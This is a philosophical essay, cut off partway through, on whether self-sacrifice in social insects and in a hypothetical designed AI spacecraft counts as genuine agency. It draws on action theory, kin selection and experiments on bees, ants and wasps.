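# Whether Engineered or Evolved Self-Sacrifice Counts as Genuine Agency

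## The question and the terms it needs

Self-sacrifice here means behaviour that kills or fatally damages an individual while benefiting others, regardless of motive. Biologists observe it in social insects, and philosophers have imagined machines designed to do it. It raises a problem in the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and merely undergoing it. If an individual destroys itself because natural selection or an engineer gave it the disposition to do so, is this something it does as an agent, or something that selection or programming brings about through it?

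In the rainforests of Southeast Asia, small workers of the ant *Colobopsis explodens* contract the gaster (the bulbous hind part of the body) until the body wall splits. This releases a sticky yellow secretion that can kill or repel a rival, and the worker dies. Laciny, Zettel and colleagues, who reported this in *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on “exploding ants”* (2018), call this kind of rupture "voluntary", which in a taxonomic description probably means only that the ant's own muscles cause it.

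The other case is imaginary. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes Sun Probe, a conscious and intelligent spacecraft whose first act is to begin a fatal three-day dive into the Sun to collect scientific data. Its makers installed the values that make it want to do this. Sun Probe knows this, approves, and believes it chose freely.

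Whether these are cases of genuine agency is really three questions:

- Does the individual itself guide what happens?
- Does it act on representations, that is, on inner states that stand for how things are and for what it wants?
- Are the goals its own?

The questions can have different answers in the same case, and a lot of disagreement about ants and machines probably comes from people answering different questions.

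### Behaviour, action and the standard account

In a very loose sense, agency is everywhere, since even acid acts on metal. Behaviour is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace it to Aristotle, who understood behaviour as self-movement, meaning movement with its source in the agent. By this definition, an ant that bursts by contracting its own muscles is behaving, but one that bursts under a boot is not. This doesn't show that the first ant is acting, because an action is something an individual does as an agent, and philosophers disagree about what that requires beyond self-movement.

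The usual account of agency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as the standard conception, goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. Suppose you come home and flip a switch because you want light and believe the switch will provide it, and the light alerts a burglar in the house. On this view, you performed one action, which was intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Alerting him is still something you did, because the event was intentional under some description. Unintentional action therefore derives from intentional action. In this early version of the view, acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which involves having a goal and some idea of how to reach it.

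Anscombe and Davidson agreed on that much, but the causal part of the account is Davidson's. He held that your reason consists of a desire (or some other favourable attitude) and a belief, which together cause your hand to move. Frederick Stoutland, in a passage that Leiter Reports (2011) reproduces, describes a chain in which beliefs and desires cause the fingers to move, the fingers cause the switch to flip, and the switch causes the light to go on. Davidson's causal view became the standard theory of action and, according to another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, may still be the most widely accepted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Anscombe among the philosophers who think that any attempt to assemble action out of simpler components must fail.

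Davidson himself raised a problem that supports her side. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he has not acted. Defenders of the causal theory therefore require beliefs and desires to cause the movement "in the right way", and spelling out the right way has been the theory's most persistent difficulty.

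The burglar example matters more for self-sacrifice than the climber example. An individual that means to attack may die as a result without meaning to, just as someone who means to turn on a light may unintentionally alert a burglar.

### Three grades of agency

The standard theory requires an agent to have beliefs and desires, which seems demanding for an ant and far too demanding for a bacterium. One response is to treat the theory as describing only one of several kinds of agency. Three grades of agency are enough to separate the questions about the ant and the probe.

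Minimal agency requires that the individual itself guides its behaviour toward a goal and corrects for disturbance. It does not need an internal representation of the goal. The best-known account of minimal agency, by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, it also requires metabolic self-maintenance, which means that the agent's activity has to keep it in existence and its most basic goal is to continue existing. Bacteria meet this condition, but artificial systems do not. The wider definition omits the condition. This choice matters for self-sacrifice because the condition would immediately rule out Sun Probe, which has no metabolism, and the ant's last act would work directly against the goal that was supposed to make it an agent. That may be the correct result, but it needs an argument and should not follow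 from the definition alone.

Intentional agency, the grade that the standard theory describes, requires an individual to act on representations of how things are and what it wants. Philosophers disagree about how to tell who has it, and their tests give very different results. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which rules out every nonhuman animal. Others attribute them to an animal whenever that best explains its behaviour, but this test is hard to apply because a drive (a simpler mechanism that pushes the animal without representing anything) often explains the behaviour just as well. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. By that standard, nothing in principle prevents a machine from qualifying. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists who also require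 the right internal states, and the individual must be able to combine those states in reasoning.

Autonomous agency requires that the individual can examine its own goals and revise or reject them. Much of the discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to have that desire. Frankfurt says that a person identifies with a desire when they want to have it and want it to be effective. Michael Bratman later described taking a stand for or against one's own motives while remaining open to re-examining it, which is closer to the definition above. Alfred Mele points out that somebody who acts on a desire he disowns still acts, though defectively. An individual can therefore fail to meet the standard for autonomous agency and still have the lower grades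 of agency.

Autonomy in this sense is a capacity, while ownership is a relation between an agent and a particular goal that makes the goal the agent's own and not merely installed. Philosophers still disagree about whether having the capacity is enough for ownership or whether the goal must also have the right kind of history, and Sun Probe is designed to raise that question.

Not everyone thinks agency comes in ascending grades. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, prefers a profile with eight dimensions, including goal-directedness, learning, flexibility and reflexivity (reflecting on one's preferences, goals and reasons). His main example is a neural network that recommends videos. He rates it high on goal-directedness, very low on reflexivity, and low to moderate on autonomy, by which he means starting actions without an outside prompt. This differs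 from the autonomy of the third grade. A profile carries more information than a grade, and it is a reminder that a system can have features of the higher grades without meeting the lowest. On Barandiaran's strict version of minimal agency, Sun Probe would have extensive representations and reasoning but would not qualify as a minimal agent.

Agency should be distinguished from consciousness, moral status and responsibility. Consciousness is the having of experiences, which the definition of minimal agency does not mention. Moral status is a claim to consideration for one's own sake. *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) bases it on having interests, so showing that something is an agent does not yet show that anyone owes it anything. Responsibility can extend beyond intentional action. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, points out that the law of negligence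 and strict liability holds people answerable even where they did nothing intentionally.

### Intention, intentionality and altruism

"Intention" and "intentionality" are easily confused. An intention is the state of aiming to do something, such as catching the early train. Intentionality is the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest synonym, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, though whoever holds it may intend nothing. Intentions also have intentionality, as do hopes, fears and memories, because they are all about something. An ant might therefore have an inner state about an intruder without intending to die, or intending anything at all.

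"Altruism" also has two meanings. In biology, behaviour is altruistic when it lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is helping out of concern for the other. Elliott Sober has argued that each can occur without the other, because a kind act may have no effect on how many children anybody has, and a purely selfish one may happen to increase somebody else's reproduction a great deal.

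It is tempting to conclude that an insect's sacrifice is only apparent altruism, because it really serves the "selfish" genes that produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* contains a good reply. Talk of genes trying to spread is a metaphor. And if ants have no conscious intentions, then they are no more selfish in the ordinary sense than they are altruistic; the contrast between real and apparent altruism just does not apply to them. (That ants lack such intentions is something the reply presumes, with the word "presumably", and does not try to establish.)

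Self-sacrifice also differs somewhat from biological altruism, which is measured by the offspring an organism gives up. On a strict count, a sterile worker's reproductive loss comes from its sterility, and its death adds nothing to that loss.

### Where a disposition comes from

A disposition to self-sacrifice can have three kinds of source. The first is natural selection over generations. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call attracts the predator's attention to itself, while its silent neighbours benefit from the warning without taking that risk. Kin selection is the main explanation of how such behaviour could evolve. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread even though the helper loses by it, if the relatives gain enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, this could explain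 how selection favoured even suicidal behaviour. "Instinct" here means a disposition shaped mainly by selection and less by the individual's own learning.

Selection can favor a behavior even if the animal does not understand what it achieves. Birds feed the young in their nest, which normally helps their kin because those young are normally their own. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Feeding evolved because it helped kin, but the cues that guide it evidently do not reliably indicate kinship. The reason a disposition exists can therefore be very different from what the individual responds to.

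The second source is learning, which changes an individual's dispositions through its own experience within one life. The third is design, in which a maker decides what a thing will be disposed to do. Unlike selection, design involves someone who had the outcome in mind beforehand and wanted it. Present AI systems combine learning and design. The developers of Crook's video recommender choose an objective, roughly the time that users spend watching, and training then forms the dispositions that serve it. Crook notes that the objective as written may differ from the one the developers had in mind, so not every disposition in such a system is there because somebody wanted it.

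None of these sources determines a grade of agency by itself, as Sober's argument about parents shows. If children do better when their parents really care about them, selection can produce parents who really care, and the evolutionary explanation does not make their concern less real. Origins may still matter, however. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare Sun Probe with a near-duplicate that reaches the same values through childhood, schooling and a choice of career, and they suggest that the duplicate owns its fatal choice more fully. Much of the dispute over engineered self-sacrifice depends on whether they are right.

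### Why self-sacrifice is a hard test

When an animal flees a predator or digs for food, the obvious explanation is that the behaviour helps it survive. Survival explains both why the behaviour exists and what goal we can plausibly attribute to the animal, so we usually don't need to separate the two questions.

In self-sacrifice, the individual that acts does not benefit. The ant's burst helps its colony, and the dive helps the scientists. The individual may be pursuing a goal beyond its own survival, as a soldier does when he knowingly dies for his comrades. Or it may be pursuing nothing, in which case the only purpose belongs to its maker or, if the behavior evolved, is a figure of speech. The soldier shows that an individual can be an agent even when its action doesn't benefit it, but unlike an ant, he can also say what he is about to do and why.

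Self-sacrifice also provides less evidence of guidance than most behavior does. When an animal fails to get food, it tries again, and an observer can see whether it changes its method. An individual can't repeat a fatal act, so it can't learn the act by trial and error. Evidence of guidance has to come from what the animal does before the fatal step and from comparing many individuals that face different threats.

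## How animals come to destroy themselves

Most well-documented cases of self-sacrifice come from social insects, usually in defence of the nest. Some workers die fighting an enemy, some die doing a routine job with no enemy in sight, and some leave the colony when they are already dying. Shorter and Rueppell (2012), in *A review on self-destructive defense behaviors in social insects*, note that nobody has worked out what makes a worker switch from ordinary to fatal defence. Biologists can describe the outward trigger and the bodily mechanics in some detail, but they know little about how one leads to the other.

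### Stings and ruptures

A worker honeybee has a barbed sting. When the bee stings a mammal, the barbs lock into the skin, and muscles at the end of the abdomen contract and release venom. The last segments of the abdomen are weakly connected, so when the bee pulls away, the whole sting apparatus tears off and stays in the wound, where it can go on delivering venom for up to a minute. The detached sting also gives off an alarm pheromone, a scent that attracts other workers to the same place.

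The bee does not die immediately after stinging. Shorter and Rueppell cite an old count in which half of the bees died within 18 hours and some lived for more than 114 hours. Before they die, such bees may keep biting and chasing the intruder. The bee's action is to sting, and its death results from the barbs and the elasticity of skin.

*Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* (Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025) divides the events that lead to a sting into detection, recruitment and attack. Guard bees at the entrance detect a large animal by sight, smell or touch. Some bees then raise the abdomen, push out the sting and fan alarm pheromone into the air, often while running back into the hive, where other bees may be unable to perceive the threat. A bee that dies in the attack may therefore have set out in response to the pheromone.

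Bees also differ in how readily they sting, and part of the variation is genetic. Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues put pairs of bees from 30 colonies in a small arena with a rotating dummy. In some colonies no pair stung it, while in the most responsive colony 81 percent of pairs did. Alarm pheromone made stinging more likely in most colonies.

The exploding ants of Southeast Asia have mandibular glands that extend all the way back into the gaster, whereas in most ants these glands are small organs in the head. Shorter and Rueppell report that minor workers (the small worker caste) burst in nine of the 17 species that biologists had examined. Before bursting, a worker may bite its opponent, wrap itself around it and press its gaster against the opponent's face. These fights are often one against one and far from the nest, so the colony gains no advantage in numbers. It may still benefit, because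 a minor worker takes less food to raise than the larger ant it disables.

Several termite species also burst, mostly from a gland in the front of the head. A soldier of *Apilitermes longiceps* bursts by suddenly crossing its mandibles, which cracks the front of the head and tears the gland open. Soldiers of *Globitermes sulphureus* can keep fighting for a few minutes after the gland has ruptured internally, and the congealing secretion traps attacking ants and helps block the tunnel. Soldiers of *Glossotermes oculatus* run or hide if disturbed outside the nest, and seem to burst only in tunnels, where there is a passage to block.

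### The bees that would not let go

Once a honeybee's sting has lodged in skin or an ant's body wall has split, the animal's anatomy makes death almost certain. Stingless bees of the genus *Trigona* instead bite and hold on, so whether a bee dies depends partly on whether it lets go, which experimenters can test.

Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues (2014), in *Appetite for self-destruction*, tested nest defence in 59 colonies of 12 stingless bee species in São Paulo State, Brazil. In each of 302 tests, they waved a black felt flag, ten centimetres square, within five centimetres of a nest entrance until bees attacked it or a minute had passed. Across the tests, 868 bees bit the flag. Three species never attacked, and their guards stayed in the entrance or backed further in. The three *Trigona* species and *Partamona helleri* attacked every time. Among the species that attacked, the average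 bite ranged from 3.5 seconds in one species to more than eight minutes in another. One bee stayed on the flag for almost 52 minutes.

Six species attacked often enough, and for long enough, to go on to a second test. The researchers let bees bite the flag, carried it 20 metres from the nest and tested 30 bees of each species. They first brushed each bee harmlessly with a small paintbrush for five seconds. If it held on, they turned to forceps, which earlier researchers had used to set off suicidal responses in ants. They clamped the bee's wings on both sides and pulled until it either let go while still able to fly or lost the ability to fly. Usually large pieces of wing or a whole wing tore off. Occasionally the body came apart and left the head clamped to the flag.

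In all six species, some bees suffered fatal damage before they let go. The share was highest in *Trigona hyalinata*, at 83 percent. It was at least 33 percent but less than half in the other two *Trigona* species, and ranged from 7 percent (about two bees in 30) to 23 percent in the three species from other genera.

This is good evidence that many of these bees keep biting through injuries that disable them, but weaker evidence for any broader claim. The target was a piece of felt, and real predators may provoke a different response. An injury counted as fatal if the bee could no longer fly, on the reasonable assumption that a bee that can't return to its nest will die. Two of the three *Trigona* species were sampled from only two colonies each. The felt catching on the bees' jaws, which have five sharp teeth on each side, probably explains little of their persistence, since bees that nobody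 pulled eventually left the flag.

A bee's persistence also doesn't show that it knows it is about to die. Shackleton and colleagues describe the bees as "willing" to suffer fatal damage, but also observed that many were so engrossed in biting that they didn't try to avoid the brush or the forceps. An animal in that state may not be responding to the injury at all.

### Deaths with no enemy present

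The Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* closes its nest entrance every evening at sunset. Tofilski, Couvillon and colleagues (2008) reported in *Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers* that between one and eight workers finish closing it from the outside and die as a result. This happens almost every night, without an attack to trigger it.

According to Shorter and Rueppell, the ants left outside had been working on the closure from the start and were not foragers that came home late. They did not try to dig their way back in. They kept kicking sand over the entrance for up to 50 minutes after it had closed, until a human observer could no longer pick it out. By morning they were gone, probably because the wind had carried them off or other ants had caught them. A colony of more than 100,000 workers can easily withstand this loss, but the benefit is less clear. The main suggestion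 is protection from ants that raid at night, though a sealed entrance may also keep out parasites or rainwater.

Workers of *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, a tiny European ant, leave the nest when they are about to die. Heinze and Walter (2010), in *Moribund Ants Leave Their Nests to Die in Social Isolation*, exposed workers to spores of a lethal fungus. About 74 percent died within ten days, and about 70 percent of those had left the nest hours or days before death. No other ant carried or drove them out. They broke off contact with their nestmates and did not come back.

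The fungus could have caused this, since some parasites change their host's behaviour in ways that help them spread. To test this, Heinze and Walter shortened the lives of uninfected workers with 95 percent carbon dioxide. Most of the workers that survived the gas but died early also left the nest before dying. So did workers dying of unknown causes in undisturbed colonies. Chapuisat concludes in *Social Evolution* that approaching death triggers the behaviour. More precisely, the ant presumably responds to some bodily change shortly before death, though nobody has identified it.

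Gassed worker ants that left the nest died sooner than those that researchers kept inside, so leaving did not prolong their lives. By contrast, bumblebees that carry a parasitic fly larva live longer if they spend the night outside, because the cold slows the larva down. The obvious benefit of leaving is that a dying ant infects fewer relatives. Chapuisat thinks this is likely but unproven, because proving it would require comparing a colony's losses to disease when its sick workers die inside and when they die outside.

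Honeybees do something similar, also without being infected. When Rueppell and colleagues treated workers with carbon dioxide or a drug that blocks cell division, both groups ate less, stopped giving food to other bees and tried to leave the hive.

### How selection can favour a fatal disposition

Kin selection can favour even a fatal disposition if the animal's relatives gain enough from it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much is enough. Selection favours a gene for helping when

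$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result. *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of the helper's gene because both inherited it from a common ancestor. For full siblings in most animals, *r* is 1/2. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, which makes *r* 3/4 between full sisters and 1/4 from a sister to her brother. A female's average relatedness to equal numbers of full sisters and brothers is therefore still 1/2.

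Suppose an intruder arrives at a nest where an old worker lives with young queens and males that are her full siblings. If the nest survives, these siblings will have 200 offspring in total, a number invented for this example.

- If she fights to the death, the nest's chance of survival rises from 90 to 91 percent. That is worth 2 extra offspring to her siblings.
- If she had lived, the work she still had left in her would have been worth 1 extra offspring to them. Her death loses them this, so *b* = 2 − 1 = 1.
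- She might have laid an egg of her own one day, but the chance was small. On average she gives up 0.1 offspring, so *c* = 0.1.

With *r* = 1/2, *rb* is 0.5, which is larger than 0.1, so selection favours a gene that makes workers in her position fight to the death.

If the worker is young and the other numbers stay the same, she has more work ahead of her, worth perhaps 1.9 offspring to her siblings. Then *b* is only 0.1 and *rb* is 0.05, which is less than *c*, so selection favours holding back. If the old worker could instead found a nest and expect 4 offspring of her own, *c* is 4, far more than *rb*, and selection again opposes the sacrifice. If she is completely sterile, *c* is zero, but her death must still help her relatives more than the rest of her working life would have, so even sterile workers should not die needlessly.

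The rule describes which genes spread, given the behaviour's average effects on the animals that carry them and on their relatives, so no worker has to calculate any of this.

Colony size also affects the result. Shackleton and colleagues point out that 20 bees are 0.2 percent of the workers in a colony of 10,000 but a fifth of those in a colony of 100. The most self-destructive bees in their study came from the largest colonies, but the study included too few species to test the relationship properly. In general, the theory is better established than the measurements. When Shorter and Rueppell wrote their review, nobody had done a full cost-benefit analysis for sting loss, body rupture or nest sealing.

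### Which individuals die

If the rule is right, self-sacrifice should occur mainly in individuals that would otherwise have few more offspring of their own or do little more work, and on the whole it does.

Honeybee queens have smoother stings than workers and can in principle sting repeatedly. Nobody has seen a queen burst in the ant and termite species whose workers or soldiers do. Among the exploding ants, only minor workers are specially equipped to burst. Age matters too. Honeybee workers more than ten days into adult life sting more readily than younger ones, and *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* (Sun, Haynes and Zhou, 2018) notes that in the termite *Neocapritermes taracua*, the workers that rupture are old. Females of the aphid *Quadrartus yoshinomiyai*, which lives in galls (hollow growths on plants), stop reproducing, store wax in the abdomen and gather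 at the edge of the gall. When a predator comes, they glue themselves to it and cannot get free.

An ant's response may also change as its life expectancy falls. Young *Myrmica* workers that spent 90 minutes in carbon dioxide started riskier jobs outside the nest early, while young *Temnothorax* workers that spent 80 hours in it withdrew from the colony altogether. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?*, a study of rescue behaviour in a third kind of ant, suggests that a drop in life expectancy makes workers take more risks and a further drop makes them withdraw. The species and doses differed, so the pattern is only suggestive.

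The clearest comparison between castes comes from Giehr and Heinze (2018), in *Queens stay, workers leave*. They worked with *Temnothorax crassispinus*, a close relative of the ant in the carbon dioxide experiment. They split colonies into parts with and without a queen, because some workers start to lay eggs when the queen is gone. Then they exposed 196 young workers and eight queens to fungal spores. Within 75 days, 158 of the workers and six of the queens had died. All 158 workers had left the nest before they died. All six queens died inside it. (The fungus did not grow from 23 of the dead workers, so a few of them may have died of something else.)

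Giehr and Heinze had expected egg-laying workers to stay, as queens do, because they too had offspring to lose. But they left like the other workers, so caste seems to have mattered more than whether an individual was reproducing. The number of egg-layers is uncertain because the fungus had destroyed the ovaries of 27 of the 41 infected workers that Giehr and Heinze dissected. Of the other 14, nine had an egg in development.

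It is unclear why the queens stayed. A queen can live for years and may have a better chance of recovering, so selection could favor staying. But queens of this genus also stop going outside once their colony is established, and they stay in even when researchers remove all the workers. An infected queen may be unable to leave, in which case the result is weak evidence of how selection has balanced her survival against the colony's.

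### The octopus mother

Octopus mothers, which don't live in colonies, die while caring for their own young. In most species the female breeds only once. She stays with her eggs, cleans them and blows water over them, eats little or nothing, and dies around the time they hatch. Researchers who revisited one deep-sea female off California found her on the same eggs over a period of 53 months, and they never saw her eat.

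Hormones from the optic glands, two small organs near the brain, suppress a female octopus's feeding after she spawns. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed these glands from females of a small Caribbean species that had already laid their eggs. The females stopped brooding, began to eat again, gained weight and lived much longer, so a lack of food or irreversible exhaustion from egg-laying can't alone explain why mothers stop eating.

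The eggs clearly benefit from her care, and fasting may help by keeping her beside them. They are less certain to benefit from her death, which may only be a side effect of the hormonal change. Either way, a female that will never breed again loses few or no further offspring by dying, so selection does little to prevent it.

### Parasites and the scorpion

Some animals bring about their own deaths in ways that benefit neither themselves nor their relatives. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* (Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich, 2013) collects examples in which a parasite needs its host to die. One tapeworm lives in fish but can mature only in a bird. Infected fish swim close to the surface and mostly ignore the birds that hunt there. Crickets that carry a hairworm jump into water, where the worm comes out to breed.

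The most closely studied case is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. Healthy rats avoid the smell of cats, but in several experiments infected rats were drawn to it. The parasite forms cysts in the rat's brain, including in regions involved in fear, and changes in the signalling chemical dopamine may be part of the mechanism. Antiparasitic drugs and antipsychotics both prevent the change in behaviour. Researchers still dispute how specific the effect is to cats.

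An infected cricket that jumps into a pond can look much like a dying ant that walks out of its nest. Both behave differently from healthy animals. But the cricket jumps because of selection on the worm's genes, and its relatives gain nothing from it. The carbon dioxide experiment is important because, without it, the behavior of the *Temnothorax* ants might also have been explained as a parasite's manipulation of its host.

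The scorpion probably doesn't kill itself at all, despite an old story that it will sting itself to death when surrounded by fire. In the 1880s the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan tried to provoke this with heat and other painful treatments, but none of his scorpions stung itself to death. Scorpions are largely resistant to their own venom. In extreme heat, a scorpion thrashes and arches its tail over its back, which can look like a deliberate sting, but the heat is what kills it.

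## Reflex, instinct and goal-directed action

A scorpion thrashing in extreme heat and a bee flying at a bear both move by their own muscles, so both are behaving in Aristotle's sense, but only the bee's flight looks like something the animal does. The concept of a reflex helps explain this difference better than that of instinct, which describes where a disposition came from, not how it works. A reflex is a fixed response that a stimulus sets off directly, as when a puff of air makes an eye blink. Much of what animals do is more flexible than a blink but takes less thought than planning, and fatal defences like the bee's seem to fall in that range.

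### Guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt tried to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality*). Causal theories such as Davidson's distinguish actions from other movements by what came before them. Frankfurt thought this was a mistake and looked instead at what is happening during the movement. The climber whose grip loosens out of nerves has the right belief and desire beforehand, but he isn't guiding his fingers as they open.

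Frankfurt calls a movement purposive if some mechanism would correct it when other forces pushed it off course. The widening of your pupils as the light fades meets this condition, since they adjust if the light changes again, but you don't widen them. For a movement to be an action, he says, the agent must guide it, not just a mechanism inside the agent. The agent can do this without constantly intervening. A driver who lets a car coast downhill may never need to brake or turn the wheel, yet he is guiding the car as long as he is ready to step in.

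Frankfurt's best-known example is a spider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walking spider directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for the spider. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists in people. Since spiders presumably don't deliberate or form intentions, the explanation of the contrast can't depend on those abilities. *Mind and Reality* questions whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions. If they do have them, the standard theory could still explain the contrast, but the spider would be a far more sophisticated agent than most people take it to be.

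The pupils pose a harder problem. Mechanisms in the body correct both the spider's legs and your pupils, but Frankfurt counts only the legs as under the individual's guidance, and he says little about why. Later philosophers have extended his idea to habitual and automatic actions, but the critical review *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems with the existing versions and supports Anscombe's approach instead.

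Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) that an organism acts when it behaves as a whole in a coordinated way, the behaviour comes from its central capacities and not just from a subsystem, and the behaviour serves functions such as feeding, mating or escaping. He calls this primitive agency. A pupil is a subsystem, so its widening isn't an action. Primitive agency doesn't require beliefs or even perception, so a single-celled paramecium that swims by beating its cilia (tiny hairs) can have it. The "natural norms" are standards of success that follow from what the behaviour is for. A spider that jumps and misses has failed by such a standard, even if it isn't aware of failing.

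Burge thinks that hunting spiders perceive their prey, but he does not attribute beliefs to them. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a spider often loses sight of its prey while approaching it, yet seems to keep track of where the prey is. A state that tracks prey the spider cannot see looks more like a belief than a perception. If Schwarz is right, the spider may also have some intentional agency, and the case for its primitive agency is unaffected.

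### Feedback and the torpedo

Engineering work led to a similar idea. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* reports that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

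*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. It calls machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". A clock isn't purposeful in this sense because, although its maker had a purpose, there is no final condition toward which the hands move. A gun isn't either, because its owner may aim it but hitting the target is no part of how it works.

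The mechanism they had in mind is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next movement. Suppose a torpedo repeatedly measures the angle between its heading and a stationary ship and turns by a fixed proportion *k* of that angle. If $e_n$ is the error after *n* corrections, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

In an illustrative case, a torpedo starts 40 degrees off course. With *k* = 0.5, it is 20 degrees off after one correction, then 10, then 5. With *k* = 2.5, it overcorrects to 60 degrees off on the other side, then to 90 degrees off on the original side, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

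Some purposeful movements are too fast for feedback. A frog's strike at a fly is probably over before a signal from the eye could change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues class this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour requires some signal from the goal at some time. The two claims are compatible if the signal can come before the movement starts, so that the frog sees the fly, takes aim and then strikes without further visual guidance. The last stage of a sting or a rupture may also work this way.

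A household thermostat also works by negative feedback. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. If correcting an error is enough for agency, the thermostat is an agent, which most people would take as a sign that the account is wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that they were defining purpose, not agency, but then feedback can't by itself settle the question about the ant. Feedback covers the part of minimal agency that involves correcting for disturbance, but not the requirement that the individual itself does the guiding.

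Some systems make more varied corrections than others, but this is a difference of degree, so it does not clearly separate agents from other systems. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, while a bee can fly round an obstacle, follow a moving target or give up. A better torpedo would also make more varied corrections than a simpler one.

Feedback also leaves the goal unclear. DiFrisco and Gawne point out in *Biological agency* that living things tend toward death from many different starting points and despite many disturbances, yet calling death their goal tells us nothing useful. The problem is sharper for the torpedo, because every successful run ends in an explosion. A record of its movements would fit the goal of reaching the ship and the goal of blowing itself up equally well. To choose between them, you would have to open the torpedo, where you would find that the steering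 responds to the direction of the ship and that nothing measures whether the torpedo survives. Rosenblueth and colleagues had ruled out that kind of evidence, since their method deliberately ignores an object's internal structure and considers only its inputs and outputs.

### The wasp that repeats itself

A well-known story about a digger wasp seems to show that instinct is too mechanical to count as agency. The female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter did this 40 times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.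 Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett returned to the story over 30 years, partly to ask whether human beings might be sphexish too.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who did the experiment and reported it in 1879, including the 40 repetitions. But when Fabre tried it on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a different species, and their wasp gave up the extra visit after between four and seven displacements. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book from which he apparently took the story mentions it in the same paragraph.

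Later studies were just as mixed. Gerard Baerends found that one species of *Ammophila*, another digger wasp, could repeat the visit up to 20 times before changing its routine. In a related species, Walter Teschner never saw more than three or four repetitions. One of his wasps nested on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away on its own. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, held it above the opening with her legs while she turned round, and pulled it in.

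In the most thorough study, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps with the prey in 15 different positions. Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times and ten broke out of the loop. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey was almost certainly useful, because prey pulled in at the wrong angle can get stuck. Teschner had noted that some wasps also use the visit to turn round inside the burrow.

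The evidence doesn't support the claim that these wasps are simple automata, but it doesn't show that they understand what they are doing either. Twelve of Brockmann's wasps did repeat themselves to the end. Yet even a wasp that repeats the visit 40 times finds the cricket each time and brings it back to the right place. She corrects for the disturbance at every step but doesn't change the order of the steps. At worst, the story counts against intentional agency in the wasp, not against minimal agency.

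Keijzer suggests that the story is popular partly because readers stop seeing the wasp as an agent and start seeing it as a mechanism once the experimenter completely controls what it does. He cites evidence that people stop seeing moving shapes as alive when they can start the display themselves. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to be careful when interpreting self-sacrifice. A *Trigona* bee that keeps biting while an experimenter pulls its wings off with forceps also seems like a mechanism, and bees don't normally encounter forceps.

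### Testing whether behaviour depends on its result

Repetition is a poor test because an animal can have good reasons to repeat an action. A better test would show whether the animal acts for the sake of the result. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, holds that an intentional agent can separate means from ends, so when one means fails it can try another for the same end. Psychologists use a related idea in an experiment called outcome devaluation, in which they make the end less attractive without changing the means.

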